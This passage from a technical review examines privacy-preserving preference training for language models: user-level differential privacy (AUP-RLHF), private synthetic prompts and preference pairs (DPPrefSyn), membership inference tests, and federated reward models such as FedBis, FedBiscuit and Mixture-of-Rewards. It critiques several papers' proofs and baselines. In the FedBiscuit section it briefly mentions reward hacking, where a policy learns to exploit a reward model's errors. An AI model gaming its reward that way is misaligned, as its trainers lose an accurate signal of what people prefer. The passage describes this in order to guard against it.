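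4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to τ, and take the step.

The agreement test uses half the privacy budget, and the noisy average uses the other half. Randomly removing people in the middle range prevents one person's data from abruptly changing who else stays in the batch.

Differences between people's average gradients should be small if everyone's records come from the same distribution, because the average of m gradients then varies from person to person by an amount that shrinks as 1/√m. With more records per person, τ can be smaller and the method needs less noise.

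The table compares the error that privacy adds to the reward weights, leaving out constants and logarithms. Limited data adds a further error of order d/√(nm), with or without privacy.

| Result | Privacy part of the error |
|---|---|
| Randomized response with ε/m per label, large m | d·√m / (ε·√n) |
| AUP-RLHF, upper bound | d·√d / (√m·n·ε) |
| Any user-level private method, lower bound | √d / (√m·n·ε) |

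At m = 1, the lower bound reduces to the one that Chowdhury and colleagues proved for single labels. The upper bound for AUP-RLHF is d times as large, so for a reward head with 2,048 features, what the method is known to achieve and what might be possible differ by a factor of about 2,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their assumption about how well the data cover the features. They also use the most favourable case, in which the features vary about equally in every direction, so the upper bound is larger for most real features.

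The theory has other problems for data sets of realistic size. It sets τ to at least 4L · log(1/δ) / √m, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. With m = 50 and δ = 0.00001, that is 6.5L. Because two people's gradients can never be more than 4L apart, the agreement test would always pass, nobody would count as an outlier, and the noise would be larger than under ordinary clipping. The proof also assumes a number of training steps of order (mn)², which is about 8 billion for 1,800 people with 50 records each. A developer has to choose a much smaller τ and far fewer steps, and rely on experiments to show that the method works.

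### Does it work on real preferences?

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 records from each of 1,800 users. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, then used it to tune the policy with PPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the policy's summaries with those the fine-tuned model produced before preference training.

At ε = 3, every private method had a win rate below 50%, meaning that preference training had made the summaries worse than fine-tuning alone. At ε = 8, all the methods improved, and AUP-RLHF did best. On Gemma-2-2B, its win rate rose from 39% to 63%. This gain is substantial, but the larger privacy budget weakens protection. Setting δ aside, an attacker who starts with a suspicion of 10% could in principle reach 99.7%.

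The small number of people may partly explain the poor result at ε = 3. According to *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), studies of user-level privacy commonly use data from around 100,000 users. With more people, a developer can use larger batches at the same ε, which spreads the noise over more gradients. This test used batches of only 50 people.

Zhang and colleagues also report how much noise each method adds on the Reddit data. They kept the total number of records fixed, so a larger m means fewer people.

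| ε | Method | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AUP-RLHF | 0.366 | 0.586 | 1.051 | 2.429 |
| 1 | User-wise DP-SGD | 1.101 | 1.284 | 1.631 | 2.402 |
| 3 | AUP-RLHF | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.461 |
| 3 | User-wise DP-SGD | 0.726 | 0.809 | 0.928 | 1.182 |
| 8 | AUP-RLHF | 0.086 | 0.102 | 0.128 | 0.189 |
| 8 | User-wise DP-SGD | 0.531 | 0.578 | 0.639 | 0.750 |

The paper states that AUP-RLHF adds less noise at the same ε and m, but at ε = 1 and m = 50 it adds slightly more (2.429 against 2.402). The advantage disappears when the privacy guarantee is strong and each person contributes many records, which is when user-level privacy is most needed.

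Chua and colleagues had already tested the same outlier-removal procedure on the Enron emails and the book summaries, with much less encouraging results. In most settings, it needed less noise than user-wise DP-SGD only if τ was below a tenth of the clipping length C, but in their data τ was about as large as C. The requirement is so strict because the noise formula contains both τ and the factor √(8 · log(e^ε·T/δ)), where T is the number of steps. This factor is about 13 for a few hundred steps at ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001.

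If the noise figures for the two methods are on the same scale, the results at ε = 3 and m = 50 imply a τ of at most about 3% of C. Either the users in the Reddit test agreed far more closely than the Enron senders did, or the clipping length was needlessly large. The paper lists neither τ nor C among the reward model's settings. It also gives every user exactly 50 records without explaining how it matched records to people. If it assigned them at random, each "user" was a small sample of the whole population, and the close agreement would be an artifact of the test, because real people differ in what they ask and what they like. Until someone repeats the test with records grouped by the people who made them, user-wise DP-SGD is the safer choice.

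AUP-RLHF's stated guarantee covers only labels, so it would not hide the tenant's hospital stay. The four steps don't seem to depend on the text being public, so the reward model itself could probably support a guarantee for everything the tenant contributed. The rest of the pipeline could not, because it fine-tunes the policy on text without adding noise. Jiang and colleagues introduced a newer definition in 2026, but it protects only one label in one record.

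### What happens to people who disagree

Removing outliers can remove a group of people who share an unusual preference. Suppose 45 of the 50 people in a batch like detailed answers and 5 like short ones. Within each group, everyone's gradient lies within τ of everyone else's, and the two groups are more than 2τ apart. The average count in the agreement test is

(45 · 45 + 5 · 5) / 50 = 41,

just above the required 40, so training usually continues. Each person in the small group is close to only five people, counting themselves, which is far below half the batch. The method removes all five, even though they agree perfectly with one another.

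If the small group had ten people, the average count would be 34 and training would usually stop. Ignoring the noise in the test, the method excludes a clearly separate minority smaller than about 11% of the batch and stops training if the minority is larger. A developer can avoid both outcomes by choosing a larger τ, but the noise increases in proportion to τ.

User-wise DP-SGD limits the influence of the same five people less. It may shorten their gradients, but each person can still contribute a gradient of length up to C, which moves the average in that person's direction.

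The removal also tends to reinforce itself. As the reward model learns the majority's preferences, it predicts their choices better and their gradients shrink. It keeps predicting the small group's choices badly, so their gradients stay large and the distance between the groups can grow. The people whose choices it predicts worst are then the most likely to be excluded from correcting it. Someone who judges answers like everyone else can also be an outlier if she asks about unusual subjects, because her gradients depend on the text as well as on her choices. Zhang and colleagues report average rewards and win rates, which can improve while the reward model gets worse for such people.

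## Releasing synthetic preference data instead of the real records

The methods so far add noise to a training run, and every further run on the same records uses more of the privacy budget, whether the developer wants to compare DPO with PPO or retrain when a better base model comes out. The developer can instead use the budget once, to build a private description of what people ask or prefer, and generate artificial records from that description. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the developer can then use the artificial records as often as necessary, with any training method, without using more of the budget.

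Synthetic records are not automatically private, because a generator trained on real text can memorise it and write near-copies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that they are "a common and dangerous misconception". The privacy guarantee comes entirely from the noise in the steps that read the private data. The paper also recommends keeping track of where each synthetic data set came from, because two sets made from the same records can have a combined privacy loss of up to the sum of their ε values, and nobody can tell this from the text.

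### Artificial prompts for human judges

Contractors paid to compare answers read customers' questions before training begins, and DP-SGD doesn't prevent this. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) searched about 12,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. They found at least a thousand sensitive passages, although the publishers had tried to remove every conversation with personal information. Their solution is to generate synthetic prompts in two stages and show those to the contractors instead.

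1. Fine-tune a language model with DP on the real prompts, then have it write a much larger number of artificial ones.

2. Group the artificial prompts into 1,000 clusters and count how many real prompts lie nearest to each cluster. Add noise to the counts, and keep artificial prompts in the proportions that the noisy counts give.

The second stage corrects a generator that writes too many prompts of one kind and too few of another. It adds little privacy loss because one real prompt changes one count by one. With 180,000 real prompts, the average count is 180, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides a single prompt and barely distorts the proportions. In the main test, this stage raised ε only from 5.94 to 5.98, and it raised MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text match, from 0.912 to 0.975 out of 1.

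Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on different sets of prompts, all answered by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives each model's win rate against the model trained on public prompts, as judged by GPT-4.

| Prompts used for fine-tuning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Public prompts from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 50% |
| Real prompts, private training, ε = 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Artificial prompts without the second stage, ε = 5.94 | 62.7% |
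| Artificial prompts, ε = 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Artificial prompts, ε = 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Real prompts, no privacy | 68.9% |

The comparison is well designed because the same model wrote all the answers. Replacing real prompts with artificial ones lowered the score by about a point, while private training on the real ones lowered it by eight. Yu and colleagues suspect that private training did worse because its noise also had to hide the answers, which are much longer than the prompts. The first row shows what a developer could achieve without any private data.

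The evidence for preference training is thinner. In a test with PPO, synthetic prompts led to similar rewards and win rates as real ones, but the scores came from a public reward model, so the test involved no private preferences. The method also protects only the people who write prompts, and its guarantee applies to each prompt separately. A developer could also protect the contractors by randomizing their labels. The usual objection to label privacy is that it leaves the text exposed, but that would matter less here because the prompts already have their own guarantee.

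Two newer methods use preference training to generate better synthetic text. In *DP-RFT* (2026), a language model writes samples, each private text counts as a vote for the sample nearest to it, and the noisy vote counts serve as the reward for PPO. The model has no access to the private texts themselves. In *Private Federated Learning Using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou et al. similarly turn private feedback from clients into a reward and tune the generator with DPO. Both methods produce ordinary text, with no record of which answer a person preferred.

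### Learning preferences first, then generating the pairs

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) present DPPrefSyn, which they believe is the first method for generating synthetic preference records with differential privacy. It aims to protect the prompt, both answers and the label in each real record.

1. Join the prompt to each answer, and use a public embedding model to turn each of the two texts into a list of 1,024 numbers. Subtract the rejected text's list from the preferred one's.

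2. Use a private version of principal component analysis to find the 20 directions that capture most of the variation in these differences. Keep only those 20 coordinates.

3. Group the shortened differences into five clusters with a private version of k-means.

4. Train a linear reward model with 20 weights on each cluster, using DP-SGD.

5. Take a public prompt and have a public language model write five answers. Draw a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and score the answers with that cluster's reward model. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Discard the pair if the two scores differ by less than 0.5.

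A linear reward model needs only this difference to predict a choice. If the tenant prefers the discreet letter, her difference points roughly from indiscreet towards discreet. People with similar tastes should have differences that point in similar directions, which is the reason for clustering them.

Reducing the number of dimensions keeps the noise manageable. On Anthropic's HH data at ε = 2, Gao and Yang used batches of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.556. The clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. The noise in each step has a length of about 0.6 with 20 weights, but it would be about 4.4 with all 1,024 coordinates.

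The component analysis and the clustering each receive an eighth of ε, and the reward models receive the rest. At ε = 2, that is 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. Each of the five reward models can use the full 1.5, because no record belongs to two clusters. This holds if neighbouring data sets differ by one added or removed record. If they can instead differ by one replaced record, the change can affect two clusters and double the privacy loss of this step. Gao and Yang also set δ to one divided by the number of records, which gives a weaker guarantee than is usually advised.

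As in Cho and Sun's design, a private linear reward model picks among a public model's answers, but only when the developer creates the data. The synthetic pairs can't contain more information about private preferences than the reward models and cluster sizes do. Their advantage is that they fit any pipeline that expects preference records.

The synthetic pairs also depend on the public prompts. Gao and Yang argue that a person's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next, so a different mix of prompts does little harm. That seems reasonable for a preference for short answers, but less convincing for the tenant's wish for discretion, which matters in letters about illness and hardly anywhere else. If the public prompts include no such letters, her preference may never affect a synthetic pair, even if a reward model has learned it.

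### The cluster sizes

The method uses the size of each cluster, which is private information, to decide how often the fifth step draws that cluster and whether to drop it. It drops any cluster with fewer than a ninth of the records, so a group with an unusual preference can be lost, much as it can under AUP-RLHF.

Gao and Yang call the list of sizes a "DP histogram", but the algorithm as printed fills it with exact counts. The privacy proof in the appendix lists three steps that access the private data (the component analysis, the clustering and DP-SGD) and divides the whole budget among them. Because the proof doesn't account for the counts, it does not establish the stated guarantee.

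The random draws probably leak very little. On the HH data, one record changes a cluster's share by about 1/160,800. With 73,900 public prompts, the chance variation in how often a typical cluster is drawn is more than 200 times as large as the effect of one record. The rule for dropping clusters is formally the more serious problem, because removing one record from a cluster exactly at the limit eliminates all the synthetic pairs that cluster would have produced. This will rarely happen, but differential privacy has to hold for every data set.

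The omission undermines the claim of a guarantee, but it is simple to fix, and the fix should hardly affect the quality results. Yu and colleagues add noise to their counts for the same purpose. The average HH cluster has about 32,000 records, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 would change its size by about 0.03%. The developer would have to use the noisy counts for both purposes and include their small privacy loss in the total.

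### Where the higher win rates come from

The main tests used Pythia-2.8B, first fine-tuned on the preferred answers and then trained with DPO. GPT-4o compared its answers with the preferred answers in the test set. "Real data" in the table means training directly on the private records, using DP-SGD when noise is added.

| Data set | Before training | Real data, ε = 2 | Real data, no noise | Synthetic data, ε = 2 | Synthetic data, no noise |
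|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 12.14% | 37.02% | 38.72% | 56.48% | 57.53% |
| OpenAssistant | 2.11% | 6.18% | 8.20% | 11.04% | 12.36% |
| TL;DR summaries | 11.64% | 62.02% | 64.52% | 68.54% | 72.20% |

On the HH data, training on private synthetic records beat private training on the real records by 19.5 points. It also beat training on the real records without noise. When neither method adds noise, the gap is still 18.8 points, so the difference in how much noise hurts each method explains less than one point of it.

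Most of the gap comes from the answers. A chat model that Meta had already trained to be helpful wrote DPPrefSyn's answers, and Pythia learned to imitate them. Fine-tuning on the preferred synthetic answers alone brought Pythia to 55.2% at ε = 2, and DPO added only 1.3 points. Gao and Yang attribute the improvement after fine-tuning mainly to the strong generator. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the quality of the preferred answers largely determines how well DPO works.

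The paper's ε = 0 baseline is Pythia before any preference training, which is too easy to beat. Without using private data, a developer could generate five answers with a public model and choose two at random or with a public reward model. Training on those pairs would also have ε = 0. The paper doesn't test this, so its results don't show how much the private preferences contributed to the 56.48%.

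The next table shows how much the choice of generator matters. It gives results on OpenAssistant for three other models after DPO, with either Qwen3-4B-Instruct or Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator.

| Model being trained | Real data, ε = 4 | Real data, no noise | Qwen's answers, ε = 4 | Qwen's answers, no noise | Llama's answers, ε = 4 | Llama's answers, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
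| Qwen-3-4B | 54.92% | 59.41% | 86.52% | 87.08% | 51.69% | 52.11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.06% | 33.85% | 36.24% | 37.08% | 36.01% | 36.66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.79% | 59.13% | 60.25% | 61.52% | 42.28% | 44.10% |

With Llama as the generator, DPPrefSyn scores lower than private training on two of the three models. Using Qwen's answers instead of Llama's raises Qwen-3-4B's score by 35 points and Llama-3-8B's by 18, but barely changes Gemma's. Removing DPPrefSyn's privacy noise raises scores by at most 1.8 points. Effort is therefore better put into choosing the generator than into adjusting ε.

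The table also shows that DPPrefSyn loses less than 2 points to noise, while private training loses between 4 and 13. One explanation is that noise does much less damage to a few small reward models than to a whole language model. But a method that ignored the private records would lose nothing to noise, so the small loss counts in DPPrefSyn's favour only if the records contribute to its results.

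There is some evidence that the reward models do better than chance. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, DPO raised Pythia's win rate from 9.3% to 11.9%, which would be surprising if the reward models were choosing at random. Gao and Yang also report that a linear reward model ordered 66% of held-out HH pairs correctly, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, although they don't state the ε for this test. It is unclear whether the models learned anything specific to these users. Almost any public reward model would have chosen the preferred answer in one published pair, which responds to a request to sort an oak tree, copper ore and an elephant into plants, minerals and animals. The preferred answer sorts them, and the rejected one only offers to help.

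### What the controlled comparisons show

Gao and Yang argue that neither better prompts nor a stronger generator explains DPPrefSyn's lead over private training, and they tested this with two controlled comparisons on OpenAssistant at ε = 4. In the first, DPPrefSyn used the OpenAssistant prompts instead of public ones and scored 10.39%, compared with 6.12% for private training. This rules out better prompts as the main cause, but the generator still wrote DPPrefSyn's answers, while people wrote the ones used in private training.

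The second comparison changes the answers used in private training. The same generator wrote candidate answers, a trained reward model ranked them, and DP-SGD trained Pythia on the resulting pairs. This raised the score for private training from 6.12% to 9.52%, above the 8.20% for real answers without noise. DPPrefSyn with its usual public prompts scored 11.85%, so better answers alone closed 3.4 points of the 5.7-point gap between the methods.

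The remaining 2.3 points come from an unequal comparison, because DPPrefSyn used 52,000 public prompts and the OpenAssistant data has only 14,167 training examples.

| Method, ε = 4 | Prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private training on generated answers | OpenAssistant | 9.52% |
| DPPrefSyn | OpenAssistant | 10.39% |
| DPPrefSyn | 10,000 public prompts | 9.55% |
| DPPrefSyn | 52,000 public prompts | 11.85% |

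DPPrefSyn leads by 0.9 points with the OpenAssistant prompts and by almost nothing with 10,000 public prompts. Where the paper reports variation between runs, it is up to about a point. The controlled comparisons suggest that the generated answers and the larger number of prompts account for nearly all of the lead. DPPrefSyn can add public prompts without weakening the privacy guarantee, which is an advantage over private training, but a developer who uses no private data can add them too.

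The private training baseline could also have been stronger. It used half the records for fine-tuning and the other half for DPO, while DPPrefSyn used all of them for its reward models. The baseline's batches were very small, with 4 to 16 records each.

### A generator that may already know the data

Another problem is that the default generator may have been tuned using the data that the HH and TL;DR tests treat as private. Gao and Yang call it LLaMA-7B-chat and cite the original LLaMA, but Meta released no chat version of that model, so they probably used Llama 2-Chat. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained that model's reward models partly on about 166,000 comparisons from Anthropic and 177,000 summary comparisons from OpenAI, which appear to be the same public collections used in the tests.

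If so, the generator had learned from these people's preferences before DPPrefSyn added any noise. *SynBench* (2025) warns that such contamination can leak data in ways the DP guarantee doesn't cover, and can make synthetic data look better than it would if the records were truly private. Both collections are public, so the tests exposed nobody, but they may overstate how well the method would work for a company whose users' preferences have never been in a generator's training data. Yu and colleagues avoided this by choosing a generator whose pre-training data ended before Chatbot Arena began collecting the conversations.

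### Attacks on the synthetic data

Gao and Yang also ran Feng and colleagues' membership inference attack on the models trained on OpenAssistant. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so random guessing scores 50%. For DPPrefSyn, it shows the range across the two generators.

| Model | Real data, ε = 4 | Real data, no noise | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 70.2% | 73.5% | 50.6–51.0% | 50.0–50.9% |
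| Gemma-2-2B | 62.9% | 65.4% | 50.5–50.8% | 50.4–51.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.0% | 70.1% | 50.5% | 50.7–51.0% |

The attack succeeds fairly often against private training. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because ε = 4 would allow an AUROC of up to 98%, ignoring δ. The attack fails against DPPrefSyn, but it fails equally without noise, so these figures are not evidence that the noise protects anyone.

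The attack fails because, as under PPO, the model never trains on the recorded answers. Private information can reach the synthetic pairs only through the 20 directions, the five sets of weights and the cluster sizes. The tenant's letter could hardly be reproduced word for word, but an attacker who knew her record might still detect its influence on which answers the reward models prefer.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on private text, had it write synthetic text, and tried to identify training records from the synthetic text alone. Their attack reached an AUROC of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news articles. Privacy tests usually plant improbable passages in the training data, because models memorise them well. But a model asked for an ordinary film review rarely repeats such a passage, so these tests understate what synthetic text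 reveals. Passages that began normally and ended strangely were easier to detect than passages that were strange throughout.

These results apply most directly to methods like Yu and colleagues', which train the generator on users' own words, although noise should reduce the leakage. An equivalent test for DPPrefSyn would plant records with an unusual preference and check, with and without noise, whether the generated pairs begin to favour it.

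## Training a reward model across many devices without collecting the data

Federated learning lets the company train the reward model without collecting the tenant's letter. To protect her with central noise or synthetic records, the company has to collect the letter first.

### One round of training

The standard algorithm is federated averaging (FedAvg), which repeats the following round.

1. The server picks a few clients at random, say ten phones out of 200, and sends them the current reward model.

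2. Each phone trains the model on its own preference records for a few dozen steps, using the same loss a developer would use on pooled data.

3. Each phone returns its new parameters and the number of records it used.

4. The server averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records:

θ_new = Σ (n_m / n) · θ_m.

Here θ_m is the set of parameters from client m, n_m is the number of records that client holds, and n is the total number of records across the selected clients. If the tenant's phone holds 5 of the 500 records in a round, her parameters get a weight of 1%. Some methods weight all clients equally so that heavy users don't dominate.

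Her letter, the candidate answers and her choice stay on her phone. The server can still identify which phones took part, and it receives the number of records each phone used and the parameters each one returned. Those parameters depend on the records and can leak them, so some systems add secure aggregation and noise.

### How adapters cut the traffic

Sending a whole language model back and forth every round is impractical on a phone, so clients usually freeze the model and train only a small LoRA adapter. According to *FedDetox* (2026), this has become the standard approach in federated learning.

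Qwen2-0.5B, a small model used in several federated tests, has 494 million parameters. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, add about 0.9 million trainable parameters to it, which they describe as comparable to a LoRA adapter. The table shows the traffic for one phone at four bytes per parameter. If ten of 200 phones take part in each of 500 rounds, each phone takes part in 25 rounds on average.

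| | Whole model | 0.9 million added parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 1,976 MB | 3.6 MB |
| One round, both directions | 3,952 MB | 7.2 MB |
| 25 rounds | 98,800 MB | 180 MB |

The phone still needs a copy of the frozen model, which is a download of about 2 GB if the phone doesn't already have it. It also has to run the whole model to calculate gradients, so an adapter reduces network traffic far more than computation.

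Averaging adapters introduces its own error. LoRA changes a weight matrix by a product BA of two small matrices, and the server usually averages the A's and the B's separately. For example, treat the matrices as single numbers, and suppose one client returns A = B = 1 and another returns A = B = −1. Each client's change is +1, but the averages of A and B are both zero, so their product is zero too. One solution is to freeze A at the same random values for every client, so that averaging the B's gives exactly the average change.

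### FedBis: training a selector

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Feijie Wu and colleagues (2024) developed what they believe was the first method for using federated learning to collect user preferences for RLHF. Their basic method, FedBis, replaces the reward model with a binary selector, which takes a prompt and two answers together and outputs "A" or "B" for the better one.

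The selector uses less memory than an ordinary reward model, which scores the two answers separately and so makes the phone keep the intermediate results of both calculations during training. The selector needs only one calculation. Each phone trains it on every pair in both orders so that it doesn't learn to favour whichever answer comes first. However, a selector doesn't give scores, so ranking four answers takes six comparisons, and the results can be circular.

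After the selector is trained, the server tunes the policy without the clients. It samples several answers from the policy for each of the server's own prompts, labels pairs of answers with the selector, and trains the policy on those pairs with DPO. As in DPPrefSyn, which uses synthetic records, the policy never trains on anything a user wrote. But FedBis adds no noise at any stage, so it gives no formal privacy guarantee.

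### FedBiscuit: several selectors that vote

FedBiscuit extends FedBis to people with different preferences. It trains an odd number of selectors, three or five in the tests.

1. Each selector trains for 50 rounds on randomly chosen clients, which makes the selectors slightly different.

2. At regular intervals, the server sends all the selectors to all the clients. Each client measures every selector's loss on a few records it has held back, and reports the losses.

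3. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss, then moves some clients to their next-best choice until the groups are equally large.

4. Each selector trains only on its own group until the next regrouping.

5. When training ends, the selectors vote on each pair that the policy generates, and the majority decides the label.

The vote is also meant to limit reward hacking, where a policy learns to exploit the errors of a reward model. An answer that exploits one selector's errors may not exploit the errors of the others.

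Regrouping adds traffic. If the server regroups every 20 rounds after the warm-up, a phone downloads three adapters 18 times in a 500-round run. That is about 194 MB, more than the 180 MB for the training itself. The reported losses also reveal to the server which group's taste each user shares, even though the user's records never leave the phone.

### What the selectors achieved

For summarisation, Wu and colleagues split the Reddit TL;DR comparisons by annotator into 53 clients. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person. The table compares the selectors with federated DPO (FedDPO), in which each client trains the policy directly with the DPO loss and the server averages the results.

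| Method | Selector | Gemma-2B policy | LLaMA-2-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | None | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| FedDPO | None | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| FedBis | Qwen-2, 0.5B | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | Qwen-2, 0.5B | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| FedBis | Gemma, 2B | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | Gemma, 2B | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| FedBis | LLaMA-2, 7B | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | LLaMA-2, 7B | 81.9% | 90.8% |

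Every selector improved the policy, but grouping the clients had no consistent effect. Grouping lowered the Gemma policy's score by 8 points with the Qwen selector and raised it by 6.5 points with the Gemma selector. Wu and colleagues point out that these annotators met periodically to agree on their standards, so there was little disagreement for the grouping to capture.

The other test used questions from Reddit, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes. The 200 clients were artificial, each with its own mix of 18 subject areas. The LLaMA policy won 4.8% of comparisons against GPT-4's answers before training, 5.0% with FedDPO, and at best 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The standard errors are about 0.3 points, so FedBiscuit's lead over FedBis could be due to chance. Because the labels came from the votes of many readers, the clients differed much more in subject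 matter than in taste.

The main results don't include a selector trained on the pooled records, so they don't show how much federated training reduces performance. They also don't compare against a policy tuned with a public reward model, which would show how much the clients' preferences contributed. FedDPO is a weak substitute for either baseline because it trains on recorded answers, while FedBis trains on the policy's own answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that this difference explains FedDPO's poor results.

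### Federated DPO and FedRLHF

FedDPO is nevertheless popular, which *FedDetox* attributes to its stability and lower memory use compared with PPO. Its privacy is harder to defend because Feng and colleagues found that DPO leaks its training records much more than PPO with a separate reward model does, and FedDPO sends a policy trained on everyone's records to new clients in every round.

*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) presents a personalised version that averages the base model across clients and keeps each client's adapter on the device. In tests on existing preference datasets, it reached a lower gradient norm than FedDPO, but its reward accuracy for each client was only "competitive". A low gradient norm means that training has nearly settled, not that people like the answers better. Exchanging the base model also loses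 the traffic savings in the table above, unless clients train only a small part of that model.

*FedRLHF* (2024) runs the reinforcement learning itself across clients and includes a proof of convergence, meaning that the repeated rounds approach a solution. It reports matching centralised RLHF on two public datasets, MovieLens and IMDb. The proof concerns the shared training objective, so it doesn't guarantee that the result suits each client or that training protects privacy. Both FedRLHF and Jiang and Sarkar's method base their privacy claims on keeping the raw data local.

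### Why differing preferences are hard

Suppose half the clients choose short letters over long ones 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, and the other half choose long ones just as often. Over all clients, each kind wins half the comparisons, so the best shared reward model has a gap of zero and predicts 50% for everyone. A separate model for each half could be right 88% of the time.

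Pooling the data would also force a compromise between users who disagree, but federated training makes the problem worse. Each phone takes many training steps towards the model that best fits its own data before the server averages the models' parameters. Because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, averaging several models that each fit their own data well can produce one that fits everyone's data badly. The server also can't look at the records to see which users disagree, and a phone may have too few records to train its own model.

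Koo and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Anthropic's HH data, divided among 10, 50 or 100 simulated clients. With FedDPO, the win rate for helpfulness against an untrained baseline fell from 52% with 10 clients to 44% with 50 and 41% with 100. Part of the fall may come from lower participation, since half the clients took part in each round when there were 10, but only a tenth did when there were 100.

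Clustering, as in FedBiscuit, reduces the disagreement in each model's training data but leaves each model with fewer records. It also requires a good guess at the number of groups. In a doctoral dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, Kim (2026) tested clustering on 40 simulated clients with four known types of preference. Four clusters recovered the types exactly. Accuracy was lower with three clusters, which merged types that disagreed, and with five, which split clients who agreed.

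### Predicting a group's answers from a few examples

One way to cope with scarce data is to train a model to infer preferences from examples. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) does this for groups of people who answered the Pew Research Center's opinion surveys. Given a few questions and the share of a group that chose each answer, the model predicts the shares for other questions. It can do this for a new group from such examples, without further training.

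Srewa and colleagues treated each group as a client, training on 60% of the groups and testing on the rest. They report an alignment score about 4% higher than with centralised training, almost identical fairness across groups, and 46% faster convergence.

The claim that federated training is faster is based on comparing 634 communication rounds with 1,180 epochs of centralised training. But every client ran six local epochs per round, so federated training made about 3,800 passes over each group's data, more than three times as many as centralised training. The extra training may also explain some of the higher score.

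The method protects groups more than the individuals in them, because somebody has to collect individual answers before a group can calculate its shares, and the predictor adds no noise. Srewa and colleagues propose using the predictor as a reward model, but they tested it only on survey questions.

### A hidden vector for each user

Koo and colleagues use one selector for all users and describe each user by a vector of 32 numbers. A small network, the encoder, uses the difference between the answers a user chose and the ones they rejected to estimate the vector and its uncertainty. The selector then uses the vector when comparing new answers. The encoder can estimate a new user's vector without further training.

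When a user has few records, their vector tends to become uninformative, because the usual training objective pulls every user's estimate towards the same default distribution. Koo and colleagues replace that default with a mixture of other clients' estimates, and each client learns which of the others to rely on. They also add a loss term that pushes users with different preferences towards different reference points.

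In the tests, half the clients held only HH comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half held only those about harmlessness. The table gives Gemma-2B's win rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Helpful, 10 clients | Helpful, 100 clients | Harmless, 10 clients | Harmless, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 43.4% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
| User vector, usual default | 66.8% | 53.3% | 89.2% | 80.4% |
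| User vector, full method | 73.2% | 60.2% | 96.3% | 92.5% |

The full method also worked for clients who had not taken part in training. In a separate test, its helpfulness win rate was 65.3% for participating clients and 63.2% for new ones. The simpler version's win rate dropped from 56.2% to 49.3%.

The gains over FedBiscuit are large, but the formula as printed can't explain them. It shifts the selector's scores for "A" and "B" by fixed amounts that depend only on the user's vector. Suppose the shared selector scores A above B by b when the helpful answer is in position A, and the user's vector adds c to that lead. If the shared selector treats both orders alike, swapping the answers changes A's lead from b + c to −b + c. A user who prefers the helpful answer in both orders needs b + c > 0 and −b + c < 0, so b must be positive. A user who prefers the harmless answer needs the opposite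 signs, so b must be negative. The same selector therefore can't satisfy both users, whatever their vectors are.

Either the code does something else, or the gains come from another part of the system. The test may not have required personalisation, because the two kinds of client held different records but did not judge the same answers in opposite ways.

The method also exposes a lot about each user. Each client sends the server the mean and variance of its vector, only 256 bytes, and the server passes these on to the clients in the next round. The vector is meant to summarize what the person prefers, so if it works as intended for the tenant, strangers' phones receive a description of her taste. The method adds no noise and offers no formal guarantee to limit what those strangers can infer from it.

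### Choosing among the clients' own reward models

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Mixture-of-Rewards (MoR), which leaves each client with its own reward model. The clients jointly train only a router, a small network that takes a question and an answer and predicts which client's reward model suits them best. During policy training, the server sends each new answer to the client that the router picks, and the client returns a score. Because MoR does not average the reward models, they can differ in size and design.

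Lu and colleagues work with models that answer questions about images. In their main test, each of three simulated clients held a different type of question. The table gives the policy's average accuracy across those types.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 76.4% |
| Best single client's reward model | 65.0% |
| Averaged reward model (FedAvg) | 69.7% |
| MoR with a fixed router | 68.4% |
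| MoR with a router that keeps learning | 80.0% |

Only the full MoR method beat the untrained policy. Disagreement between clients can't fully explain why the other methods failed, since even the best single reward model made the policy worse. MoR's advantage depends on updating the router during policy training, but the printed rule for that update credits a reward model when the training objective fails to improve. This is probably a misprint, but it affects the step MoR needs to beat the untrained policy.

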